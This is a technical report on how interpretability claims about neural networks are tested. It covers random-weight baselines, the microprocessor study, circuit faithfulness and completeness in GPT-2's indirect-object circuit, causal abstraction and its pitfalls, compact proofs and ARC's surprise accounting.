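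*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems. It describes an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A standard correction would remove the weak correlations. Harder cases are results well above chance but no better than those from a random network.

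Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found such a case when they trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. Label scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models, especially in the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control where each word's representation was new random noise each time the word appeared.

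A random network can produce good labels because the text already has structure. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features, such as particular words, and D contains their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active, and an autoencoder can find them. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests they were more abstract, but the label score did not reflect this.

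A label such as "active on the word Tuesday" can be true even in a random network, but the control undermines the further claim that the model learned the feature. Heap and colleagues say that their results do not imply that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. The control also affects only the prediction about when a feature is active. A random model's output is meaningless whether or not someone changes a feature, so a label like "baseball" could not pass a steering test there.

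Korznikov and colleagues used a control that can also cast doubt on tests of effects. They kept the trained language model but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, the decoder's directions in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

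| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test replaces some of the latents for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. Training selects which latents to replace, so even arbitrary directions may combine into a good edit. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether any single latent has the right label.

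The comparison is less damaging than it looks in the table, because the soft-frozen version is not very random. Its directions can turn 37 degrees from their starting points, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, so they still have a lot of room to learn. With completely random decoder directions, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should have to beat these baselines clearly.

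*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends similar comparisons for every method, except in exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses. A researcher who analyses 20 randomised networks and finds that the real one scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper argues that many of the field's improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is its answer to the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics.

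### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Nobody knows the correct labels for the parts of a large network, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502. The chip powered early home computers, and an almost identical version powered an Atari games console. Using a simulation, they could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

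They first disabled each transistor in turn. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might need, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because disabling it stopped only that game.

Recording the transistors' activity did little better. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined directly helped set it. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as a few underlying patterns, using a technique related to the sparse autoencoder. Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These labels were correct, but they explained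 little about how the chip processes information.

Electrical engineering students learn a much better account of how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to change the values in small stores called registers, often through an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, even with complete data and unlimited freedom to experiment.

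The "Donkey Kong transistor" is a hard case for the definition of component knowledge, because its label correctly predicts how disabling the transistor affects all three games. The label would probably fail on a fourth game. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. A label therefore needs testing on behaviours unlike those used to choose it, preferably simple ones.

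Neuroscientists disagree about how much the study reveals about brains. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" because brains differ from chips in so many ways. Anthony Zador largely agreed with Jonas and Kording that current methods might never explain how the brain computes. Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from processors to brains, and note that newer methods might have done better.

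Sejnowski's objection is weaker for artificial networks, because researchers can record and alter them as completely as the simulated chip. But a method that succeeded on the chip could still fail on a language model, because a small team designed the chip in tidy modules and training follows no such plan. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that testing methods on hand-picked, easily understood systems may produce methods that find only the simple mechanisms researchers already expect.

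The chip also gives a reason to doubt the order of the levels. An engineer identifies a transistor as part of an adder by tracing its connections rather than watching it alone. If the same is true of a neural network's components, people will sometimes need to know how they interact before they can label them correctly.

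## The third level: how components interact to produce behaviour

Correct labels for every component of a network would not be enough to predict what the network does. In the three-unit network, A detects "at least one input is 1" and B detects "both inputs are 1". If the output unit added B's activation instead of subtracting it, both labels would still be true, but the network would return 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

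Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies to neural networks the view from the philosophy of biology that a mechanism consists of parts, their activities and their organisation. To explain a mechanism, people divide it into parts, work out what each part does, and show how the parts together produce the behaviour. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, write that many interpretability studies leave out the last step. These studies find a part that affects the behaviour and treat its location as the explanation. Neuroscientists had the same problem with speech. They had long known which brain circuits were involved, but understood what each one did much better only after someone proposed a sequence of steps for recognising speech.

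### Circuit claims and their tests

Barez and colleagues trace the idea of a circuit to research on image networks published in 2020, which treated networks as features joined by understandable algorithms.

The usual tests of whether a circuit really carries out a behaviour come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, and let F be a score for how well either performs the task. To find F(C), researchers remove everything outside the circuit and run what is left. A good circuit should pass three tests:

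- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
- Completeness: for every set K of the circuit's parts, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small, so the circuit and the model still match after both lose the same parts.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of other parts such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so every part matters in at least some conditions.

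Faithfulness here compares only the scores of the circuit and the model, so its meaning is narrower than elsewhere in this report. Suppose a model has two identical routes from input to output, and either is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit containing only the first route is faithful but not complete. If researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still succeeds by the second route. A circuit containing both routes passes all three tests.

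### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used these tests on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of more than 100,000 examples. The score F was the average difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. F was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

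A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, and it "attends" to the positions it takes information from. The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

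| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", detect that the word has occurred before and record where |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the result to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
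| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but along one route, such as the direct route from a head to the output, they substituted the activity from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered. They found the name movers first, then looked for heads that affected where the name movers attend, and then for heads that affected those.

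Wang and colleagues also found that the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass the S-inhibition heads the position where the repeated name first occurred, rather than the name itself. When they altered the position information coming from these earlier heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the names but kept the positions, it fell less than 8% as much.

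Some of the labels depend on this knowledge of interactions. Wang and colleagues named the S-inhibition heads for their effect on other heads, so they could not have finished labelling the components before studying how they interact. Researchers already knew induction heads as components that continue a repeated pattern, but in this circuit their output marks a position, so someone who relied on the established label would have misunderstood their role.

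Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model avoids whichever name is repeated, then repeating both names should cause errors. They tested this by adding a sentence to the middle of each passage, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the heads do in them.

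The circuit had mixed results on the formal tests. It achieved 87% of the model's performance, with a score within 0.46 of the model's. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets whose removal made the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original score.

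A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. It did much worse on completeness, because it left out heads that the model uses when other heads are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from the model, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Someone choosing between the circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the one that predicts this result worse.

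The account also covers only attention heads, not the model's MLP layers, which process each position separately. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit depends on these layers, but Wang and colleagues did not explain what the layers contribute.

### How the score depends on the method of removal

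Researchers remove a component by replacing its activity with zero, with its average over a set of texts, or with its activity on a different text. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections but tested by removing whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead removed individual connections, keeping track of word positions, which best matches the original claim. The median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit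 favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The percentage recovered also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before calculating it, or calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave much higher figures, and that the results for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The 87% therefore measures the circuit's average performance rather than how well it matches the model on a typical sentence.

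Better measurement won't remove all of this variation, because different methods can test different claims. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny network whose weights came from a known program. The program calculates the proportion of characters that are the letter x up to each position in a text. One connection in the network carries only the position numbers, which are the same for every text. If researchers remove the connection by substituting its activity on another text, nothing changes, so they would leave it out of the circuit. If they instead set its activity to zero, the network loses the position numbers and fails, so they would include it. Both answers are correct, and the right method depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the behaviour to be explained. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network and another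 like it. All three recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of removal to search for each circuit as to define the correct one.

This fits the definition of the third level, which requires people to predict the effect of an intervention. A claim such as "the circuit explains 87% of the behaviour" becomes a prediction only when someone specifies the intervention.

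### Starting from an algorithm

Wang and colleagues first found the parts and then worked out the algorithm. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, an approach based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network and changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part.

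Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first calculates x + y, holds this partial sum at some location L, and then adds z. To test it, they use an interchange intervention, which replaces the activity at L with the activity that a different input produces there:

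1. Run the network on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at L. If the hypothesis is right, this represents 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replace the activity at L with the recorded activity.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. If L held y + z instead, the network would add the source's 5 + 6 = 11 to the base's 1, which also makes 12. Changing the last number of the source to 9 separates the two hypotheses:

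| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the proportion that match. For n pairs of a base input bᵢ and a source input sᵢ, interchange intervention accuracy is

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[N(bᵢ; L ← sᵢ) = A(bᵢ; V ← sᵢ)].

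Here N is the network's output after the swap at L, A is the algorithm's output after the same swap of its variable V, and 1[…] is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9 and L holds y + z, the hypothesis that it holds x + y will predict the network's output correctly on only 6.7% of all possible pairs. A score of 100% on every pair, with a similar result for the location that holds z, would establish that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers test a sample of pairs and often get a score below 100%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats such a score as a measure of approximate abstraction.

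Unlike a probe, the test rules out parts such as unit C, which hold information that the network never uses. Swapping the activity of such a part would change nothing, so the hypothesis would fail.

A variable may also be spread over several units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network in which no single unit represents "the first two inputs are equal". One unit is active when the first input is larger and another when the second is larger, so the inputs are equal when the two units have the same activation. In larger networks, researchers use distributed alignment search. This method learns an alignment map, usually a rotation of activation space, that converts the activations into new coordinates. Researchers then swap one or more of those coordinates and convert the result back to activations.

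Causal scrubbing, a related method from 2022, makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as testing hypotheses through "behavior-preserving resampling interventions". For example, if L holds only x + y, replacing its activity on (1, 2, 3) with its activity on (0, 3, 8) should still give 6, because x + y is 3 for both inputs. A different output would show that L also carries other information the network uses. Miller and colleagues call causal scrubbing rigorous but often impractical, because it treats every path through the network separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

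A researcher who starts from an algorithm reverses part of the order of the levels. They write down what the network might compute, which resembles a formal description, before identifying any component. The algorithm is only a guess until the swaps succeed, when it counts as knowledge of the network.

### Results from larger models

Geiger and colleagues introduced the approach in 2021 and tested it on two networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known procedure gives the right answers. A network based on BERT, an early language model, scored 88% on the task, and swaps showed that it partly followed the procedure. A simpler network scored 46% and showed no such structure.

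*MIB* (2025) describes the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which lets researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. One of its tracks uses interchange intervention accuracy to measure how well methods locate an algorithm's variables. One task is two-digit addition, for which the schoolbook algorithm adds the ones, adds the tens, and carries a 1 if the ones come to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 has none. If a researcher found where a model stores the carry and replaced its value in the first sum with its value from the second, the model's answer to the first should change to 81.

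Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets more than 99% of these sums right. Yet when the benchmark's researchers used rotations to look for the carry, they could not match it to anything in the model. The failed search does not show whether the model adds in some other way or stores the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. The model's high accuracy is also no evidence that it uses the method taught in schools.

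In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method they called circuit tracing. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from features that are easier to label, and graphed how the features active on a single prompt affect one another and the output. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output Sacramento. Replacing the state, a hidden intermediate value, resembles swapping the partial sum in the addition example.

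They reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph includes error terms for activity that the features fail to reproduce, and the method does not explain why attention heads attend where they do. A successful graph also covers only one prompt, whereas the indirect-object circuit covers a family of sentences.

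### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Even a circuit with a perfect score may have rivals that score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, present this as a problem of identifiability, a statistical term for whether the evidence allows only one answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain how a network produces a behaviour, a person must say which algorithm it uses and where in the network each step happens.
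2. Two explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level of detail, conflict if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.
3. The standard tests give perfect scores to many conflicting explanations of a single network.
4. Passing the tests therefore does not show that an explanation is the right one.

They supported the third premise by exhaustive search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to do the same task as the three-unit network, then ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that did the task perfectly. There were on average 535.8 ways to label each circuit's units as logical operations. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other matched the network on every swap.

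A unit can have several labels because its activity can often be divided in more than one way. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the unit detects that at least one input is 1. If the researcher counts only activations above 1.5, the unit detects that both inputs are 1. Either label fits the unit's activity perfectly, and later units may be consistent with both.

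Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after about four operations.

Someone could reject the second premise, because a network may contain two routes that both do the task. An account of either route would then be true but incomplete. The 85 circuits only had to work on their own, which is a test of faithfulness. Many of them would probably fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because they leave out routes that the full network also uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for the parts they exclude, but that requirement would not settle how to label the parts of a complete circuit.

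Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is a good reply when rival explanations agree about every intervention. If they disagree about one, researchers can carry it out to see which is right, but until then, people who hold either explanation can't be confident about the result. Choosing the simplest explanation is less promising. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that using one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation that is completely different from the simplest one.

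These networks are tiny, and large models trained on many tasks might allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear needs to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. So passing the usual tests doesn't seem enough to justify calling a circuit "the" mechanism, which is a claim on the highest rung of Pearl's ladder. Researchers can still claim that particular components interact in a particular way, and that changing one of them will have a stated effect.

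### Matching any algorithm to any network

A second objection concerns the alignment maps that connect an algorithm to a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that causal abstraction becomes meaningless unless researchers limit these maps:

1. An algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of a network if some alignment map makes all the swaps match.
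2. The definition allows maps of any complexity. Researchers usually choose rotations because they assume that networks store information in directions, but there is growing evidence that some information is stored in other ways.
3. If maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak conditions a suitable map exists for every algorithm that solves the task and every network that solves it.
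4. The existence of such a map therefore reveals nothing about how a particular network works.

Sutter and colleagues prove the third premise under five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. Every layer must have different activations for different inputs and be able to produce every output. The network must have enough room to line up with the steps of the algorithm, and it must solve the task.

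The addition network shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the network really calculates y + z first. As long as the activations at a layer still differ for every input, a complicated map can recover x, y and z from them and calculate x + y. After a swap, the map can return activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The hypothesis that the network calculates x + y will then pass every swap, even though only the map calculates it.

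Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With rotations, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's ability to do the task during training.

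Allowing only simple maps blocks the theorem, but Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers then need a reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information simply, which is part of what they were trying to find out. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Parasite Features* that simple maps can mislead too. They tested the absurd hypothesis that an English verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent language model follows this rule, yet they found a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, under which swapping the "gender" variable strongly shifted the model towards the verb form that the rule predicts.

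The map works by joining two unrelated directions. Suppose a model's activations have a coordinate g for gender, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another coordinate, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for each. A linear map can treat g as the variable to swap and hold n − 1.5g fixed. For "man", n − 1.5g = −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. If a researcher swaps in g = 1 from "woman" and keeps this value fixed, n becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the verb turns plural. The verb changes because the map moves n whenever the researcher changes g, even though the model never used gender to choose the verb.

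The same thing can happen with a hypothesis more plausible than the gender rule. The team applied this kind of map to the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, and it succeeded where rotations had failed. They then removed the two directions that the map relied on. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly seemed to need the supposed carry. They acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated, but they also found that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The corresponding directions lined up for a rule that models do follow, in which a singular or plural subject determines the verb.

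Geiger, Harding and Icard, who defend causal abstraction, think generalisation and prediction are the best way to decide which maps to allow. A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. In one of the 2025 experiments, flexible maps did fail when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. That test catches some false matches but not all, since the map for the carry also worked on sums held back from its training. A different intervention, removing the directions altogether, cast doubt on that map.

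## The fourth level: formal descriptions and how their quality is measured

Someone who has traced a circuit may be able to predict what an intervention will do but still not know how accurate the whole network is. At the fourth level, people have a description from which they can deduce such facts without running the network on sampled inputs. The weights are in one sense such a description, because they determine every output exactly. A trace of the network's arithmetic, called the "straightforward explanation", proves its output for one input, so traces for every possible input would prove its accuracy. But nobody could produce all of them for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word inputs.

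A useful formal description must therefore be much shorter than the traces or take much less work to use. It must also show why the result holds, which a proof can fail to do. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of zero-knowledge proofs, which are used in cryptography to convince people that a statement is true without revealing why.

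### Compact proofs for a network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured descriptions by the proofs people can build from them. They trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random starting points, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to check every one.

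Each proof establishes that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. It starts with a general argument that a certain calculation C, applied to the weights of any network of this design, never gives a result above that network's accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular network then gives the bound:

C(weights) = b ≤ accuracy.

Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in C. Proofs range from a trivial one, which takes no computation and shows only that the accuracy is at least 0, to running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation.

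To find proofs between these extremes, the researchers worked out how the networks solve the task. Each network has a single attention head, which mixes the four numbers, giving more weight to larger ones, and copies the mixture to the output. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.44. If the input is 10, 7, 12, 3, the head gives about 92% of its attention to 12 and 8% to 10, so the network outputs 12. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since accuracy did not fall when the researchers removed the effect of position on attention.

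The "cubic" proof relies on the head taking a weighted average, which means that a network that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on the original one. For 10, 7, 12, 3, the simpler inputs keep the largest number and the last number and use at most one other value, as in 10, 10, 12, 3 or 7, 7, 12, 3. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. "Sub-cubic" proofs save more work by checking only two numbers at a time, and some also replace the network's attention scores with a simplified version that depends only on the size of the number being attended to.

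A proof must assume that everything it leaves out does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained activity with the worst possible values, where other researchers might use zeros or averages. Shorter proofs leave out more, so they guarantee less:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
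| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Sub-cubic with attention simplified further | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to powers of two. Unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about its structure. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores to look up for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

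Knowing how the network is put together made the cubic proof about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, with a loss of less than five percentage points. That is good evidence that mechanistic knowledge can shorten a proof. The evidence is weaker among the shortest proofs. For example, simplifying the attention scores halves the unexplained dimensions, but the proof takes slightly more operations. Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies, but 100 of them were variations on the sub-cubic proof.

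Some of the differences come from mathematical technique as well as knowledge of the network. Suppose one part of a score is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and another part is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. The total is always 10. A proof that bounds each part separately can guarantee only that the total is at least 0, because it allows y to be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoided this by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding them. Without that step, the 70.2% in the table would be 34.9%. But they knew where to use it because they had found which parts of the network barely vary.

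They also compared the 151 networks using proofs of the same length. The proofs guaranteed more for networks that the simplified attention scores fitted well. In the clearest case, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. So a more faithful explanation seems to give a better proof, although other factors matter too.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, recommends compact proofs as a test for any causal explanation of a network, regardless of how researchers found it. The test measures both the strength of the guarantee and the number of operations it takes, but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Someone could reasonably prefer a 95% guarantee that takes 34 million operations or a 70% guarantee that takes 2 million, depending on what they need it for.

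### When proofs demand too much

Small errors are a serious obstacle to proofs about larger networks. If a calculation contains 100 unrelated errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, they mostly cancel out and the total is typically about 10. A proof that can't rule out the worst case must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to add up. Their networks also had only one layer and no MLP layers, and they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

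The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the project, concluded that guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes making a best guess instead, by assuming that the parts of a network have no special relationship and revising the guess whenever someone points one out. For example, someone who wants to know how often the digit 0 occurs in π can treat the digits as random and guess one time in ten, without a proof. ARC produced an estimate of this type for one of the largest-number networks. The estimate roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the errors instead of bounding them, and came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did. However, such a guess can be wrong if there is a relationship that nobody has noticed.

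### Surprise accounting

Since a best guess is not a proof, its quality needs another measure. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which counts how much of a model's behaviour still looks like a coincidence once someone has explained it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and a one-in-eight event has 3. The surprise of the explanation covers everything in it that just happened to work out. ARC compares this to the length of a proof, and compares the surprise that remains given the explanation to the tightness of the proof's bound. The two surprises have the advantage of sharing a unit.

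ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
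| One half always gives the opposite result to the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss and carries 1 bit. Stating that the final gate is an OR gate rather than an AND gate takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs true three-quarters of the time, so this reduces the information in each output to log₂(4/3) bits, or about 0.415. The last explanation takes 1 bit for the final gate, 7 for a matching pattern of AND and OR gates in the two halves, and 15 for a pattern of NOT gates. It leaves nothing to explain, because it shows that the two halves compute a statement and its opposite, so one of them must be true and the OR gate always outputs true.

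ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into the model to decide whether a better explanation might exist. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The designer of the logic circuit chose one half at random and then had to make 23 yes-or-no choices so that the whole circuit would always output true. Those choices applied 23 bits of optimisation, and the explanation's total surprise is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with less surprise. ARC says people fully understand a model when the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select it.

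By this measure, a lookup table is sometimes as good an explanation as any. The three-unit network from earlier sections has only four inputs, so getting all of them right carries at most 4 bits of surprise. An account of units A and B that had to state the signs of six weights would take at least 6 bits. Only the account of A and B predicts what happens when someone removes B, but the measure does not count this, because the behaviour to be explained was only that the network gets the right answers.

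### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters and challenged other researchers to explain them. The smallest of the three networks it discusses in detail has ten parameters. The network receives two random numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and must give the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

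The network has two hidden units, which it updates after each number:

h₁ = ReLU(u x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(W h₁ + u x₁)

scores = V h₂

The two weights in u bring in each new number, the four in W carry activity from the first step to the second, and the four in V turn the final activity into a score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the higher score.

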